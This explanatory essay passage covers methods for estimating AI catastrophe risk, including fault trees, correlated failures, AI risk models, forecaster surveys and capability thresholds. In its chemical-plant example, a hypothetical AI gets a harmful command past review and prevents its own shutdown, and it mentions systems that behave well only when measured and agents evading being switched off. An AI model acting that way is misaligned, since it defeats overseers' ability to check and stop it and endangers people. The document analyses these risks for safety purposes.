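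A fault tree starts with the disaster and works backwards to its causes. Suppose an AI system controls the valves at a chemical plant, and poisonous gas escapes only if three things happen together. The system gives a wrong command (1 in 100), the command takes effect without review (1 in 10), and the operators fail to shut the system down in time (1 in 100). An AND gate joins causes that must all happen. If they are independent, the engineer multiplies their probabilities:

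1/100 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough to produce the event. For example, a command might escape review because no reviewer is on duty (5%) or because the reviewer approves it without looking (5%). The chance of at least one of these is 1 − (0.95 × 0.95), or about 1 in 10, which could be the source of the middle figure.

An event tree starts with the first failure and works forwards. Out of a million commands, 10,000 are wrong. Reviewers stop 9,000 of these, operators shut the system down in time in 990 of the remaining 1,000 cases, and gas escapes in the other 10. The answer is the same as before, but the event tree also predicts 990 near misses, which the company can compare with the number at the plant long before it has seen many leaks.

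Testing the whole plant directly would take much longer. To be 95% confident that the chance of a leak is below 1 in 100,000 per command, the company would need about 300,000 commands in a row without a leak. It could estimate the chance of each of the three smaller failures from a few thousand trials.

### When one cause defeats every safeguard

Multiplying the three figures works only if one failure doesn't make the others more likely. The general rule is:

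P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A happens) × P(C if A and B happen)

Carlsmith set out his six claims about power-seeking in this form, with each assuming the ones before it.

Now suppose that once in every 10,000 commands, the system gives a harmful command, gets it past review and prevents the shutdown. For the other commands, the three failures are independent and as likely as before.

| | Independent failures only | With the shared cause added |
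|---|---|---|
| Wrong command | 1% | 1.01% |
| No review | 10% | 10.01% |
| Failed shutdown | 1% | 1.01% |
| All three together | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 9,100 |

The risk of a leak is now 11 times as high, but someone who tested each safeguard separately would hardly see a difference, because shutdown still fails only about 1% of the time overall. In the cases that matter, where a wrong command has already escaped review, it fails about 10% of the time.

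Causes other than a goal can also make several safeguards fail at once. A power cut could disable both the reviewer's screen and the shutdown switch, and similar models can make correlated errors. Engineers give the shared cause its own branch, joined to the rest of the fault tree by an OR gate. The usual calculation then works again, but someone has to estimate the probability of the new branch.

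The electricity company's records would supply a probability for a power cut. No comparable record exists for systems that act against their checks, and such a system might behave well whenever someone was measuring it. Someone who holds the Degree view might put the probability of this branch near zero, while someone who holds the Kind view might put it at 1 in 100. They could agree on every other figure in the tree and still disagree about the total by a factor of several hundred.

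### What the new risk models can do

Several groups have tried to adapt these methods to AI. Jackson and Malcolm Murray each led one of these efforts and also co-wrote the 2026 workshop paper, so its criticisms apply to their own work.

Murray and colleagues proposed a method in 2025 that first estimates how much harm criminals would do without AI, then how much AI adds. For example, if 20 groups each attack hospital networks twice a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $10 million of damage per success, the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI attracts ten more groups, lets each group attack three times a year and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $72 million a year, 3.6 times as much, even though no single factor has doubled.

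The modellers use ranges instead of single figures. They ask experts what a model's score on a hacking test implies for each step of an attack, then use a computer to draw thousands of combinations from the ranges and see how much the total risk estimate varies. A companion study by Barrett and colleagues applied the method to cybercrime and found that AI increased the risk across different types of attack, though for different reasons.

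Jackson and colleagues' own 2026 proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a table of probabilities for each item. It can represent a shared cause like the one at the chemical plant, but each yes-or-no cause added to an item doubles the size of its table. An item with three such causes needs 8 rows, and one with ten needs 1,024. A standard network also can't contain feedback loops, so it is a poor fit for Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, in which small harms reinforce each other for years.

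Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts to describe what remains unsolved. Most current models treat their inputs as independent, which they call "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malware, for instance, is probably also good at hiding it, so two steps of an attack become easier together. Modelling these links is laborious, because five inputs have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45.

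Modellers can study only a few of the ways AI might cause a disaster, so their totals are likely to be too low, and many current estimates may be lower bounds. Most models describe one attack against one set of defences, although attackers and defenders both adapt. The data are also incomplete, since companies may report their successes more readily than their failures, and records of cyberattacks often don't show whether AI helped.

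The most serious difficulty is checking the estimate. Insurers can compare a flood model with past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe haven't happened. Researchers can test parts of a model, for example by giving novices access to an AI system and measuring how much better they become at hacking. They can also vary an uncertain input to see whether the result changes. Passing such tests makes a model more trustworthy, but its estimate of the total risk could still be badly wrong.

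The models are still useful. Two models might give different estimates of the expected damage, while the results of both show that protecting hospital backups would prevent more of it than training staff to spot fake emails. A hospital deciding how to spend its budget needs only that ranking. Building a model also forces people to write down assumptions that others can dispute.

### What forecasters expect

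When researchers lack data, they ask people for their judgement. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity with experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* reports that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by the end of the century at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

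The institute then tried to find out why such people disagree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and members of the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned participants, who were all experts. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours reading, arguing and making forecasts, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

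They forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was strict, requiring human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The arguments themselves may have changed people's forecasts even less than these figures suggest. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

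Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both also thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived.

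The participants also looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and bring the groups closer together. The best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, on average. The sceptics generally wanted demonstrations of danger rather than theory. The Hugging Face break-in was a demonstration of a sort, although those agents made little effort to hide from the people who could switch them off.

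A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thinks the sceptics' refusal to change their minds is strong evidence, because a complicated argument that can't persuade people with good forecasting records is probably not a good one. But those records are weaker support here than they seem. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given this only a 2.3% chance, while experts had given it 8.6%.

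Overall, though, the experts were about as accurate as the other group on the 38 questions with known answers, which covered subjects from AI to clean energy. People's accuracy on these questions was also almost unrelated to how much long-term risk they expected, so it doesn't yet show which group to trust about 2100.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a larger panel about AI catastrophe, this time defined as an event caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), gives the median expert's answers for two possible futures: a slow one, in which AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

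| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. The Threshold view rests on the same reasoning. Some panelists thought smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

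Most expect at least one smaller disaster. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so on this scale the superforecasters are slightly more worried than the experts. The causes they mentioned most often were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, which mostly fit the Degree view.

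Some estimates of catastrophe are much higher than the 1% in the table. Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, and Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance, within five years, of "AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions". The two figures can both be right because they cover different outcomes. An AI system could gain a dangerous capability without anyone using it, while the institute's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. Readers therefore need to know how catastrophe is defined to understand a probability given for it.

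### Capability thresholds

Because these numbers are so uncertain, some people would rather do without them. Chin's step-by-step scenarios show where someone could interrupt a chain of events, without any estimate of how likely those events are. Many AI companies use capability thresholds, levels of AI ability at which a company promises to add safeguards or stop. Sixteen developers made such commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

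The case for thresholds is that a company can test what a model can do today, but nobody can test whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. Thresholds also let people act before anyone has been hurt. Similarly, biological weapons treaties ban the weapons outright, without requiring each country to estimate the chance that it will use them.

The main objection is that choosing a threshold still requires a judgement about probability, which the threshold can hide. Suppose a company promises not to release a model that raises a novice's chance of breaking into a water company's network from 1% to more than 5%. If 200 novices try each year, a model just below the limit could lead to eight extra break-ins a year. If only two try, it would lead to one extra break-in about every 12 years. A limit of 5% might be reckless in the first case and reasonable in the second, so the company's choice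 of limit relies on a guess about the number of attackers, even if nobody wrote it down. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that decision-makers rely on implicit forecasts in any case.

Thresholds can also be too vague to enforce. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, which identifies the right worry but doesn't specify how much help is too much.

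A defender of thresholds can reply that a rough judgement is often enough. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, because both were far too high. People whose estimates differ enormously could therefore support the same limit. This argument works best for cheap precautions, such as testing a model before release. Someone who puts the risk at 20% might accept a ten-year halt to AI development that someone who puts it at 0.12% would consider a terrible waste.

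Regulators could instead set the limit as a probability. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. A numerical limit makes it clear how much risk is considered acceptable, but applying it requires an estimate of the risk, and today's risk models tend to miss some of the ways a disaster could happen. An estimate above the limit from an otherwise sound model is still a good reason to act, but an estimate below it is not enough to justify releasing a system, because the dangers left out could still make it too risky.
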